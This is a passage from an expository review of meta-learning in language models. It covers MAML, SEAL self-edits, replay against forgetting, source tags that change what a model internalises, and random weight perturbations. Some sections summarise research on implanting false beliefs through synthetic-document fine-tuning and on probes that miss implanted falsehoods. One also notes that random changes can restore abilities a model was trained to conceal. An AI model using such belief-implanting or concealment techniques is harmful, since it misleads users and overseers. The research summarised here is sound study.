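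The same paper compares the method with MAML, trained on the two tasks of running left and running right. To adapt to a chosen direction, Evolvability ES tested 40 mutations and kept the best, while MAML took one policy-gradient step, estimated from trial runs. After adapting, the entropy version ran farther than MAML, and the variance version did about as well as MAML. Random mutations of the MAML network produced less varied behaviour and shorter distances. A network that adapts well to gradient steps may therefore respond poorly to random changes, so calling a network evolvable means little without specifying the kind of update.

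The objective rewards only diversity, but the mutations were useful here because the researchers measured diversity by where the robot ended up, and the tasks also depended on where it ended up. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) distinguishes selection for diverse behaviour from the selection for adaptiveness used in an evolutionary version of MAML.

### One gradient step in place of a prompt

A language model can often use a fact more flexibly when the fact is in its prompt than when it learned the fact through fine-tuning. For example, a model fine-tuned on a sentence like "A is B" often can't answer when asked who or what B is, although the question is easy with the sentence in the prompt. But the model has to process the prompt's text again for each question, and only a limited amount of text fits in a prompt.

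Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2025), in *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?*, used meta-learning to make a single gradient step work more like a prompt. In the inner step, the model learns to predict the words of a short text. The outer step adjusts the initial weights so that the updated model, without the text in its prompt, gives the same answers as the original model with the text. Because the original model supplies the targets, no one has to label the answers. Using correct ("gold") answers as targets gave nearly the same results.

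Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with about a billion weights. One test was SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The table shows results with gold answers as targets, including some for a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that restricts updates to a few directions.

| How the model receives the passage | Accuracy on SQuAD |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 35.2% |
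| One gradient step, no meta-training | 47.3% |
| One gradient step after meta-training | 58.6% |
| One step on an adapter, no meta-training | 45.1% |
| One step on a meta-trained adapter | 72.0% |
| In the prompt | 87.7% |

Meta-training all the weights closed about 28% of the gap between an ordinary gradient step and a prompt, and the meta-trained adapter closed about 61%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the adapter did better because restricting the updates reduced overfitting.

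To test whether the model had simply got better at guessing answers to SQuAD questions, the researchers took the gradient step on an unrelated passage instead. Accuracy fell to 29.7%, worse than with no passage at all, so the content of the passage mattered. There was still some overfitting. The model answered 34.7% of the training questions correctly only after the step on the passage, compared with 12.8% of new questions.

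Meta-training on a different dataset also helped little. Using WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, raised accuracy after an update on SQuAD passages from 47.3% to only about 48%. The method also worked poorly for updates on many passages at once. The model meta-trained on single passages scored 57.2% after an update on one passage but 39.6% after an update on sixteen, below the 42.6% that a model with no meta-training scored after a sixteen-passage update. Meta-training with sixteen passages at a time raised accuracy after a sixteen-passage update to 46.6%.

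Memory is another obstacle, because the outer step needs a separate copy of the adapted weights for each example in a batch. Sixteen examples nearly filled an 80-gigabyte chip, even with this small model. Zhang and colleagues expect that more meta-training on larger and more varied data would give broader results, but they lacked the computing power to test this.

A related approach, test-time training, updates some of a model's weights while it reads a long text, so that the weights store information from earlier in the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) applies the MAML idea by training the initial weights so that the model predicts well after these updates. In a toy example, the resulting model did almost as well as one with full attention, which can look back at everything it has read. When training did not account for the later updates, the model barely improved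 on a simple baseline.

Explicit meta-training may not always be necessary, however. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) adds test-time updates to models that were not specially prepared for them. Its method raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 5.6 points on LongBench-v2, a test of questions about long documents.

### Models that write their own training data

Meta-learning can also improve the data a model learns from. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system that trains a model to write "self-edits". A self-edit contains training examples or settings for an update, such as the learning rate.

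In SEAL, a model learns the facts in a passage by first writing several self-edits, each a list of implications of the passage. The system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each self-edit and tests the copies on questions about the passage, without the passage in their prompts. It then trains the original model to produce more self-edits like the one that worked best. SEAL and MAML both score performance after an update, but SEAL's outer loop mainly changes which update the model will receive, whereas MAML changes how the weights respond to a given update.

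Zweiger and colleagues tested this on SQuAD passages with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights:

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| With the model's own implications, before SEAL training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| With implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| With the model's own implications, after SEAL training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

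Fine-tuning on the passage alone had almost no effect, so most of the gain came from how the data presented the facts. After two rounds of SEAL training, the model's own data was slightly more useful to it than data from GPT-4.1, a much more capable model. The advantage was larger when one update covered 200 passages, even though SEAL training had only used updates on one passage at a time. Asking for longer self-edits also helped, but SEAL training added a similar improvement on top of that.

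In a second experiment, a smaller model chose how to train itself on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. It could select ways to vary the examples, such as rotating them, and settings such as the learning rate. After SEAL training, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20% before. That is 29 of 40 attempts on only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose because the model could solve them with the right training. With a training setup designed by people, the model solved all eight.

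SEAL is slow because each self-edit takes 30–45 seconds to evaluate. It also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions too, but then its mistakes could distort the reward.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) broadens the definition of a self-edit to any executable procedure that a system specifies to improve its future performance, which could include changes to the software around the model. In its experiments with Qwen3-8B, however, the model still chooses only training data and settings, and a fixed procedure carries out the update.

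### Forgetting

An update that teaches a model something new can make it forget what it knew. When Zweiger and colleagues applied a series of self-edits for different passages, accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse. SEAL's reward covered only the current passage, so training did not discourage this forgetting.

Replay, a common remedy for forgetting, mixes older examples into the new training data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) finds that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting, and that text generated by the model itself works equally well and can be used when the original data is unavailable. Replay cannot prevent all forgetting, because a model has a limited capacity to store information.

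Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, tested whether replay also protects skills it does not rehearse. "Self-preservation" here means only that a model helps retain its own abilities. Before an update, a frozen copy of the model wrote practice questions and answers for four familiar kinds of task. The researchers mixed these with the new training data and tested the updated model on four other tasks.

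In one experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to classify opinions in Chinese text. Without replay, its average accuracy on the four other tasks fell by 4.3 percentage points. Replaying a single kind of task hardly helped, as accuracy still fell by 4.0 points. With self-generated replay of all four kinds, accuracy rose by 1.1 points. The model learned the new task about equally well in every case. Variety in the replayed tasks therefore seems to matter, as variety in past environments did for the evolution of useful mutations.

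Cho and colleagues also let the model choose two of the four kinds of task to replay, given information about what it was about to learn. They measured retention, the share of previously correct answers on the other tasks that stayed correct. With 4 billion weights, retention was 95.7% when the model chose the tasks and 92.9% when they were chosen at random. Models with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion weights did no better with their own choices than with random ones. The same model chose the tasks, wrote the replay data and learned from it, so the result doesn't show which of these abilities improved with size.

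Replay is less attractive when the total amount of training data is fixed. In a small experiment with medical questions, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of 256 new examples with self-generated replay. The largest drop on any other task shrank from about 1.6 to 0.7 percentage points, but the improvement on medical questions also fell, from 1.2 to 0.5 points. The smaller drop may be partly due to training on fewer new examples.

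## How ordinary training teaches a model what to learn from

MAML and Reptile are designed to improve later learning. Ordinary training minimises only the loss on the current examples, but it can also change how much a model learns from later ones. This effect is called implicit meta-learning. In the best-studied case, a language model learns more from new statements if they carry the mark of a source that was reliable earlier in training.

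### A possible cause in gradient descent

Nichol and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning a pretrained network works so well partly because ordinary training also produces the extra term in the Reptile expansion. If so, pretraining has already moved the weights to a place where a step on some examples also helps with others.

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a related effect. They compared ordinary minibatch training, known as stochastic gradient descent, with gradient flow, the smooth path that the weights would follow if every step were infinitely small and used the whole dataset. After one pass through the data, and on average over all orders of the minibatches, the weights end up close to the path of gradient flow on a modified loss:

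L + (η/4) × (average of ‖g_k‖² over the minibatches)

Here L is the loss on the whole dataset, η is the learning rate, and g_k is the gradient on minibatch k. Training therefore acts as if it also had to keep the minibatch gradients short. If each minibatch has B examples, drawn at random from a much larger dataset, the modified loss is about

L + (η/4)‖g‖² + (η/4B)Γ

where g is the gradient of L, and Γ is the variance of the gradients, meaning the average squared distance between one example's gradient and g. The last term is a penalty on this variance. It weakens as batches grow, because a minibatch gradient is an average in which the differences between examples partly cancel.

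To test the formula, Smith and colleagues trained an image classifier with a very small learning rate, which makes the natural penalty weak, and added the penalty to the loss by hand. This raised test accuracy. The best strength for the added penalty matched the best learning rate in ordinary training, which is consistent with the formula.

Either low gradient variance or gradient agreement can occur without the other. With one example per minibatch, the two penalty terms add up to η/4 times the average squared length of the examples' gradients, which does not depend on their directions. Turning two gradients towards each other lowers Γ but raises ‖g‖² by the same amount. In the two-weight model, with one example that has a target slope of 0 and another that has a target slope of 2, the penalty at slope 1 is η(u² + v²)/4. This is lower for the version (1, 1), which responds less to a small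 step. Gradient flow also contains the same inner-product term as Reptile, so that term does not come from the noise or the finite size of the steps. The theory gives a good reason to expect ordinary training to change gradients, but a weaker one to expect it to make them agree.

The derivation also requires the learning rate times the number of minibatches per pass to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. It covers plain gradient descent, but the main experiment on implicit meta-learning used Adafactor, which, like Adam, adapts the step size for different weights.

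### Reliable and unreliable tags

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) trained a language model on statements from two artificial sources and tested whether it then learned differently from each.

The data concerned 4,000 famous people, most of whom appeared only under an alias, a meaningless string such as "xyz". A definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was a random six-character string that stood for the source. Other training examples were questions and answers that used only the alias, such as "What did xyz do?", answered "Queen". Each person had six questions, on gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. The researchers replaced most exact dates with decades or centuries, because an exact birth date could identify a person without any definition.

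Definitions and questions were separate training examples, so the model could use a definition to answer a question only if it had stored the definition in its weights.

| Type of definition | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable tag | 1,000 people, with questions whose answers fit the definition | 320 new people, no questions |
| Unreliable tag | 1,000 people, with questions whose answers contradict the definition | 320 new people, no questions |
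| Tag not seen before | None | 320 new people, no questions |
| No definition | 400 people, questions only | 240 new people, who appear only in the test |

In the first stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights for 20 passes through the data. The model was better at answering questions it had not trained on when it had seen a definition with the reliable tag than when it had seen no definition. Definitions with the unreliable tag made its answers slightly worse, so it made some use of them even though they were misleading.

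In the second stage, the model trained for ten passes on definitions of new aliases. This data contained no questions, so the tag was the only clue to which definitions would be useful. The researchers then asked the model all six questions about each new alias and counted an answer as correct if it was true of the person in the definition.

The model answered more of these questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. It had internalised those definitions more, meaning that it treated their content as true when answering later questions. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. Each run used new tags and aliases and a new division of the people into groups, so the meaning of any particular string can't explain the difference. The training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to reproduce them about equally well.

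Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the result to MAML, because in both cases training reaches weights from which later steps generalise better. But the preference for one tag did not reduce the loss in the second stage. It would be useful only if each source stayed as reliable as before.

### An unfamiliar tag

The researchers also asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, with questions such as "What is the name of xyz?" The model had never trained on such questions. It gave fewer correct answers overall, but the gap between the reliable and unreliable tags was larger.

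One result does not fit the idea that the model had learned to trust the reliable source. On these naming questions, definitions with a tag that first appeared in the second stage did even better than those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they trained on all the data in a single stage, definitions with the reliable tag did better.

The model had clearly learned to treat the two familiar tags differently, but it may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable one. The first stage may also have associated both tags with questions about a person's attributes, which would give an unfamiliar tag an advantage on questions about names. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

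### What the effect depends on

If the model learns from how well each tag predicts useful definitions, a less consistent tag should have less effect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied the share of definitions for which the tag correctly indicated whether the definition was true. At 50%, where the tag carried no information, the model treated both tags alike. As the share rose, so did the difference in how strongly it internalised definitions with each tag. At 95%, the tag could outweigh direct evidence. In the first stage, the model internalised false definitions with the usually reliable tag more than true definitions with the usually unreliable one, even though it had trained on questions that showed which definitions were true.

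The effect also depended on word order. It was strongest when the name came last, after the tag and the alias in either order. On naming questions, it disappeared whenever the alias came after the name, which matches the trouble language models have in reversing a fact learned through fine-tuning (the reversal curse). It also disappeared on these questions when the tag came last, though a weaker effect remained on the ordinary questions. A language model predicts each word from the words before it, so a tag at the end comes too late to influence how the model learns to predict the name from the alias.

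Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion weights and grew with model size. This may be partly because larger models have learned more about the people. A definition that links an alias to Socrates helps little if the model hasn't learned where Socrates lived. Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models also showed the effect. The results for T5-3B, which has a different architecture, are less clear, because its accuracy fell during training and it showed no effect on one of its two datasets in the two-stage version.

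A model can show the effect without pretraining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on aliases for the numbers 0 to 99, with questions about whether an alias's number was in a list of eight numbers. Over 50 runs, the effect was weak but statistically very clear. It depended on how much the network needed the definitions. With more than the original 12 training questions per alias, the network could reach about 99% accuracy on new questions, and the definitions stopped making a difference in either stage.

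The effect also appeared in an image classifier. The "alias" was a three-by-three grid of handwritten digits, the "name" was a grid of labels, and the tag was a row of black and white squares along the top of the picture. In each question, one digit was highlighted and the network had to give its label. The effect appeared with at least 50 pairs of grids and grew with the number of pairs. However, the classifier trained on all the data in one stage, so questions about some grids and definitions of others could interact throughout training. This makes the result weaker evidence than the two-stage experiment.

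### Gradient agreement or selective retrieval

Krasheninnikov and colleagues considered two main explanations. One is that the first stage increases gradient agreement between definitions with the reliable tag and the questions about them. A step on a new definition with that tag would then also improve the answers to related questions.

They tested this on the people reserved for the second stage, using a model that had finished only the first. The gradients of definitions and questions agreed more when the definition had the reliable tag, as measured by both the inner product and the cosine similarity, which ignores gradient length. Given the one-step formula, this is good evidence about how the tag changes learning, but it does not show why training produced the agreement.

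The variance penalty is a doubtful cause. It favours short gradients, but the gradients for the reliable tag were longer. The measure closest to variance, the squared distance between the gradients of a definition and its questions, was no smaller for the reliable tag and may have been larger. For the people in the first stage, all three measures showed more agreement for the reliable tag, but the model had trained directly on those examples.

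Varying the batch size is another test, because the variance penalty should weaken as batches grow. In single-stage training of Pythia 2.8B, the tag effect weakened with larger batches and almost vanished at about 16,000 examples, essentially the whole dataset. But accuracy also fell on every kind of question. A model that learns little from any definition can't show much difference between two kinds of definition, so the result doesn't isolate the penalty. With Pythia 1B, the trend also showed signs of reversing at the smallest batch size, 32. A better test would compare batch sizes at which the models reach the same overall accuracy.

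The other explanation is selective retrieval. During the first stage, the model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways and learn to retrieve mainly those with the reliable tag. The model would then store new definitions with that tag in a similar place in the weights, so it would retrieve them more often too.

To look for signs of this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe was trained to identify which tag an alias's definition had, based on the model's activity while the model answered a question about that alias. It failed when definitions used the standard order of tag, alias and name, and could not even detect whether the alias had a definition. It succeeded when the alias came first. The tag effect occurred with both orders, so it probably doesn't require the model to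 work out the tag while answering.

The model might still use a different form of retrieval, in which it always reads from the place where it stores definitions with the reliable tag and gets something close to random when nothing is there. The probe should then detect whether a definition existed, unless the information was in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The two explanations are also compatible, since a shared storage place could be why the gradients agree. The evidence for gradient agreement is stronger, but its cause remains unknown.

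### Tags that acquire a meaning

The first stage did more than give the two tags meanings something like "is" and "is not". Krasheninnikov and colleagues partly tested this by skipping that stage and using those words in the definitions. The model internalised the "is" statements more when the test asked for names, but not when it asked about attributes such as nationality. Even if the tags did acquire such meanings, the training loss gave the model no direct reason to apply them to questions about new aliases.

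Ordinary descriptions can also affect later training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of fictional chatbots, without examples of their replies. One of these chatbots was described as using words that begin with vowels. They then trained the model in seven rounds on answers with a rising share of such words. After four rounds, about half the words in its answers began with a vowel. A comparison model with no earlier fine-tuning reached that level only after seven rounds, so extra fine-tuning in general, rather than the descriptions, could explain the difference. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no significant difference. Only one fictional chatbot was suitable for this test.

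### How prior belief affects what a model learns

The tag experiment varied the source of a statement, while other studies vary the statement itself. They usually do this with synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of generated texts, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat a false claim as true. These studies reach different conclusions about which claims are easy to implant, partly because they measure different things.

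*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures how far a belief moves. *What happens when you train models on false facts* uses a probe that separates true from false statements to estimate how likely two Llama 3 models "consider" a claim to be:

| False claim | 3B model, before → after | 8B model, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect instructions for baking cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.09 → 0.47 |
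| Astronomers discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| The results of calculations depend on location | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.40 → 0.94 |

Claims with low starting values had the most room to rise. Related statements that the false claim should make more likely also tended to rise less, or to fall, when their starting values were higher. The average rank correlation between starting value and change was −0.67 for these statements and −0.39 for their negations. Beliefs near 0 or 1 were therefore less stable than those in the middle.

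This fits the mathematics of a gradient step, since a model that gives the training text a low probability has a larger error and so tends to get a larger update. Part of the pattern may arise because training on false claims also blurred the distinction between obviously true and obviously false statements, which pulls extreme values towards the middle. But unrelated statements showed no systematic trend, so blurring is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The probe may also be a poor measure of belief in such small models. Before any training on the claim, it gave a value of 0.68 to the idea that the results of calculations depend on location.

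A belief that is easy to change may not stay changed. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, a 2024 study, measures how long injected facts survive while training continues on other data. Facts that conflicted with common knowledge lasted for tens of thousands of training steps, longer than facts that were consistent with what the model knew or completely random.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts of varying plausibility in models to measure how deeply the models believed them. They tested whether the models used the facts in indirect reasoning and defended them when challenged. One false fact was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believes this should also raise its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Most of the implanted facts passed such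 tests, but those that contradicted basic knowledge about the world, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were more brittle.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on a mixture of implanted true and false facts. These probes missed several implanted falsehoods about events close to or after the end of the model's training data, but could still pick out most of the others. Fine-tuning can therefore change what a model asserts even against a strong prior belief, and the change can last a long time. But the new claim may fit poorly with the rest of what the model has learned, which makes it easier to argue the model out of it.

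The tag experiment used meaningless aliases, about which the model had no prior beliefs. In that respect, its definitions resemble reports of events that happened after training ended, which are among the easiest claims to implant deeply. It is not yet known whether a reliable tag would also help a model internalise a claim it already had good reason to reject.

A tag can also make a model act on implausible claims without any further change to its weights. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. Facts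 that contradicted what the model knew well were again less robust when questions assumed the truth. Unlike in the study by Slocum and colleagues, the method also worked less well for facts about events after the end of training, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore teach a model how to treat a source, but here the documents trained that behaviour directly, and the test involved no new learning.

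### Realistic pretraining data

No one seems to have demonstrated the tag effect on realistic pretraining data yet. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used only toy datasets and list this among the main limits of their work. They cite a related experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in which a fixed string at the start of useful documents helped a model answer questions about them. In that experiment, a document's usefulness depended on how often its subject came up, not on whether its content was true.

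Real text rarely has such clear labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models judge sources, points out that pretraining usually mixes documents without identifying their sources. A model must then tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Researchers have trained models with web domains or document identifiers attached to the text, but these models are small proofs of concept.

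Models pick up some information about real sources. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) finds that models which process both images and text treat some news outlets as more credible than others, and that these preferences correlate with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The study covers eight outlets and concerns how a model judges material in its input, so a model could have these preferences and still learn equally well from every outlet during training.

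In the tag experiment, a less consistent tag had less effect. Real sources are right about some things and wrong about others, so the effect could be weaker in pretraining. It could also be stronger, because the effect grew with model size and the largest model tested had only seven billion weights. A direct test would take a model pretrained on ordinary text and fine-tune it on new claims written in the styles of reliable and unreliable sources, with the same mix of claims in each style. If the model then used the claims in the reliable style more, pretraining would have taught it what to learn from.

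Such a model would not necessarily favour the truth. In the tag experiment, the reliable source was the one whose statements matched the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories or misunderstandings that are widespread in the data can appear to support one another, so a model might learn to internalise more from the sources that repeat them.

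## What small random changes do to a pretrained model

A random change to a network's weights is the closest counterpart to a mutation because it contains no information about any task. If such changes often help, the reason must be the weights that training produced. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reports that random changes help surprisingly often in large pretrained language models. Other researchers have since matched the most striking results without changing any weights, and separate work finds that long pretraining makes weights more fragile.

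### Solution density

Let s(θ) be a model's score on a task when its weights are θ. A random change ε adds to each weight a separate number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Solution density is the probability that such a change raises the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

It corresponds to Kumawat and colleagues' count of useful mutants for their small programs, except that here a change only has to improve the score, not make it perfect.

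Gan and Isola measured solution density in Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights, using σ = 0.005. Density rose with model size for every margin they tested, including a gain of 5% in accuracy. They also counted how many of 500 random changes did not lower the score. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the share rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Because the largest model had more weights to change, the total length of a typical change was about eight times greater than in the smallest.

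These percentages are values of δ(0), which counts ties as successes, so even a change that did nothing would count. A change that altered a few borderline answers at random would raise the score about as often as it lowered it. A share of 64% therefore mainly shows that large models tolerate random changes. The densities for positive margins are better evidence that large models benefit from these changes.

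Gan and Isola also asked whether the helpful changes make the model better overall or turn it into a specialist. They ranked 500 changes by their effect on each of seven tasks in maths, programming, story writing and chemistry. They then calculated spectral discordance, which is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings. It is 0 if every task ranks the changes in the same order and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Spectral discordance rose with model size. They interpret this as specialisation, meaning that a change that helps most with one task tends to hurt others.

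Chance could produce the same pattern. In a small model, a harmful change tends to hurt every task, which makes the rankings similar across tasks. In a large model, most changes do little harm, so the rankings depend less on this shared harm and more on luck with particular questions. Discordance could then rise with model size even if no change produced a real specialist. Ranking the same changes on a second set of questions from each task would help distinguish the two explanations.

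### One-dimensional signals

To see what makes useful changes common, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves. The network predicts the next value from a stretch of a curve, then uses its own predictions as input to keep going. The training curves included straight lines, sine waves, sawtooth waves and square waves. They then made 1,000 random changes to the weights and looked for ones that improved the network's continuation of a particular straight line.

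| Pretraining | Effect of random changes |
|---|---|
| None | Small changes barely altered the output, and larger ones altered it without giving good continuations |
| All types of curve | Different changes gave different kinds of continuation, some of them close to the test line |
| Straight lines only | The network was already almost perfect, and its neighbours behaved much as it did |

Only varied pretraining gave useful neighbours, which fits the evolutionary simulations in which varied environments made mutations more useful. But the network trained on straight lines had almost no room to improve on them, so this test can't show whether narrow pretraining would leave a network without useful neighbours for a task it had not mastered.

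A short stretch of curve often fits several types, and the network with varied pretraining could not reliably identify the type. When Gan and Isola selected random changes that worked well on one type, predictions also improved on new curves of that type. The network had already learned to draw such curves, so the selected changes may have mainly made it more likely to draw that type.

Gan and Isola suggest that pretraining produces the kind of starting point that MAML is designed to find, and compare this to the Baldwin effect. They leave open whether variety is also the main cause in language models, and which part of pretraining is responsible.

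### Guessing, selecting and voting

If useful changes are common enough, one can adapt a model by guessing. Gan and Isola's method, RandOpt, has three steps:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model and add a different random change to each, with σ between 0.001 and 0.003.
2. Score every copy on 200 examples of the task and keep the best 50.
3. Give each new question to all 50 copies and choose the most common answer.

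RandOpt often matched or beat PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, using the same amount of training computation. On Countdown, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 63.6%, while either reinforcement learning method left it at about 10%. RandOpt failed completely on networks with no pretraining, whatever their size. It also did not help GPT-2, which has about 0.1 billion weights, and gains on Countdown became large only at around 1.5 billion weights.

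Random changes can also restore abilities that a model was trained to conceal, so Gan and Isola considered whether this is all RandOpt does. They think it isn't, partly because RandOpt works on the base version of OLMo 3 7B, whose training data and methods are public.

Most of the gain depends on the vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) reports averages over five models and five tasks of 41.9% for the original models, 43.5% for the best single changed copy of each, and 56.3% for the vote of 50 copies. That vote takes 50 times as much computation per answer as the single attempt allowed to models trained with PPO or GRPO. When Gan and Isola used voting for those models too, their accuracy on Countdown with OLMo 3 7B rose to about 79%, closer to RandOpt's 85%.

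Part of the gain also comes from better formatting. GSM8K's automatic checker counts a correct answer as wrong unless it follows a particular marker. Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's results on 1,319 questions with Qwen2.5 3B. Better formatting contributed 19.0 percentage points, and correct answers to questions that the original model had got wrong contributed 12.3. Only 0.7% of questions went from right to wrong. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% in this analysis, compared with 79.8% in the main results, so the breakdown seems to use a stricter format rule. Some of the 12.3 points come from voting rather than better weights, because a vote can correct reasoning errors that individual copies make.

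A "task expert" in this work is a model that scores well on the task, for whatever reason. For example, when Gan and Isola selected changes to an image generator by how blue its pictures were, they found copies that made bluish pictures, which count as experts only because they score well on blueness.

### The same gains with frozen weights

Before a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), it gives every token in its vocabulary a numerical score. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added a random number to each of these scores instead of changing the weights. Each "copy" of the model has its own set of random numbers, which stays the same for every token it writes and every question it answers. For example, one copy might be slightly more likely to write "so" and less likely to write "therefore". As in RandOpt,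 they then tested the copies on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and let them vote.

The table shows results for OLMo 3 7B on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems.

| Method | Random versions tried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | None | 63.3% |
| Changed weights, with selection and vote | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Changed weights, with selection and vote | 5,000 | 80.7% |
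| Random output scores, with selection and vote | 1,000 | 81.3% |
| Vote among 50 ordinary samples | None | 77.7% |

The difference between 81.3% and 74.7% overstates the advantage of leaving the weights alone, because it almost disappears when the weight-changing method gets five times as many attempts. Dufour and colleagues made a closer comparison, using Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 attempts for both methods. They found no significant difference between the methods in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Random output scores did significantly better in three of the others and significantly worse in the remaining three, none of which involved a reasoning task.

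The last row of the table uses no random changes or selection. The model answers each question 50 times, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Gan and Isola also tested this method and reported 66.8% on Countdown with OLMo 3 7B, but Dufour and colleagues got about 92%, as good as changing the weights. Much of RandOpt's apparent advantage over simple voting may therefore come from how the original comparison ran the voting.

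Selection still matters in weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. On Countdown with Qwen2.5 1.5B, voting among ordinary samples reached 24.9%, compared with 33.2% for copies with randomly changed weights and 40.4% for copies with randomly changed output scores. Each copy keeps its random change from one question to the next, so a copy that does well on the 200 examples may also do well on new questions. Ordinary samples are drawn anew for each question, so they can't be selected in this way.

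Changing the weights slightly resembles changing the output scores because the approximation behind the one-step formula also gives the shift in scores that a small weight change causes. Dufour and colleagues calculated these shifts for OLMo 3 7B and compared them with the real ones. At σ = 0.001, the approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which a random change altered the model's preferred token. The location of the change in the network also matters little. Randomly changing just one component of the first layer gave at least 85% of RandOpt's improvement on Countdown.

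The approximation gets worse quickly as the changes grow. It predicted 47% of altered tokens at σ = 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. Gan and Isola measured solution density at 0.005, so this explanation applies much better to the voting method than to the density measurements.

Dufour and colleagues also looked for useful neighbours of an image model with 6.7 billion weights. They randomly changed the model's weights, retrained its final classifying layer after each change, and tested it on unfamiliar kinds of image. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by at most one point, compared with five to six points from adjusting the classifier's output scores.

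### Density, specialisation and competitiveness

Dufour and colleagues reproduced RandOpt's gains, so the claim that it competes with standard training methods still holds in a narrow sense. But the gains are no longer evidence that experts surround the pretrained weights, because voting among varied answers produces the same gains without such experts.

The evidence for specialisation is also weaker. Dufour and colleagues examined the changes that RandOpt selected for Countdown with OLMo 3 7B. The best one improved accuracy by 11 points on the questions used to select it, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. On 200 new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7% and randomly chosen copies 69.4%, so most of the apparent expertise was luck. On a chemistry task that involved sorting reactions into ten classes, voting with the Qwen models scored exactly the same as always giving the most common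 class. These results make it more likely that chance explains some of the discordance, although they don't directly test whether changes that help one task hurt another.

The density claim is the least affected. Gan and Isola measured density on single changed models, without voting. They also tested models with up to 32 billion weights, while Dufour and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion. In the Countdown test, the original model scored 67.7% on the new questions, slightly less than the randomly changed copies. This fits the idea that many small changes are harmless or mildly helpful. One could also describe random output scores as changes to a small extra set of weights at the end of the network. On that reading, useful random changes exist, but many only change which words the model prefers.

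Zhang, Yang and Kasneci provide some evidence that the neighbourhood contains more than this. They combined random changes into a single model, which gives one answer and so cannot benefit from a vote. Their method averages the changes, giving more weight to those that scored well and pointed in compatible directions. It then scales the result to a suitable length, keeps it only if it helps on held-out examples, and can repeat the process from the new weights. The resulting models averaged 50.0%, compared with 41.9% for the originals, and beat the best single changed copy in 24 of 25 cases. On Countdown and a set of olympiad maths problems, some of the improvement came from correcting wrong answers and some from better formatting.

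As in the comparison with Price's equation, an average of small changes weighted by their success approximates a gradient step. The result therefore shows that random changes contain usable information about which way to move, even when none of them is an expert. The scaling also matters, because random changes in a large network are almost perpendicular to one another, so a plain average of 50 is only about a seventh as long as each of them. This may be why Dufour and colleagues raised Countdown accuracy only from 66.6% to 68.4% by averaging the selected models.

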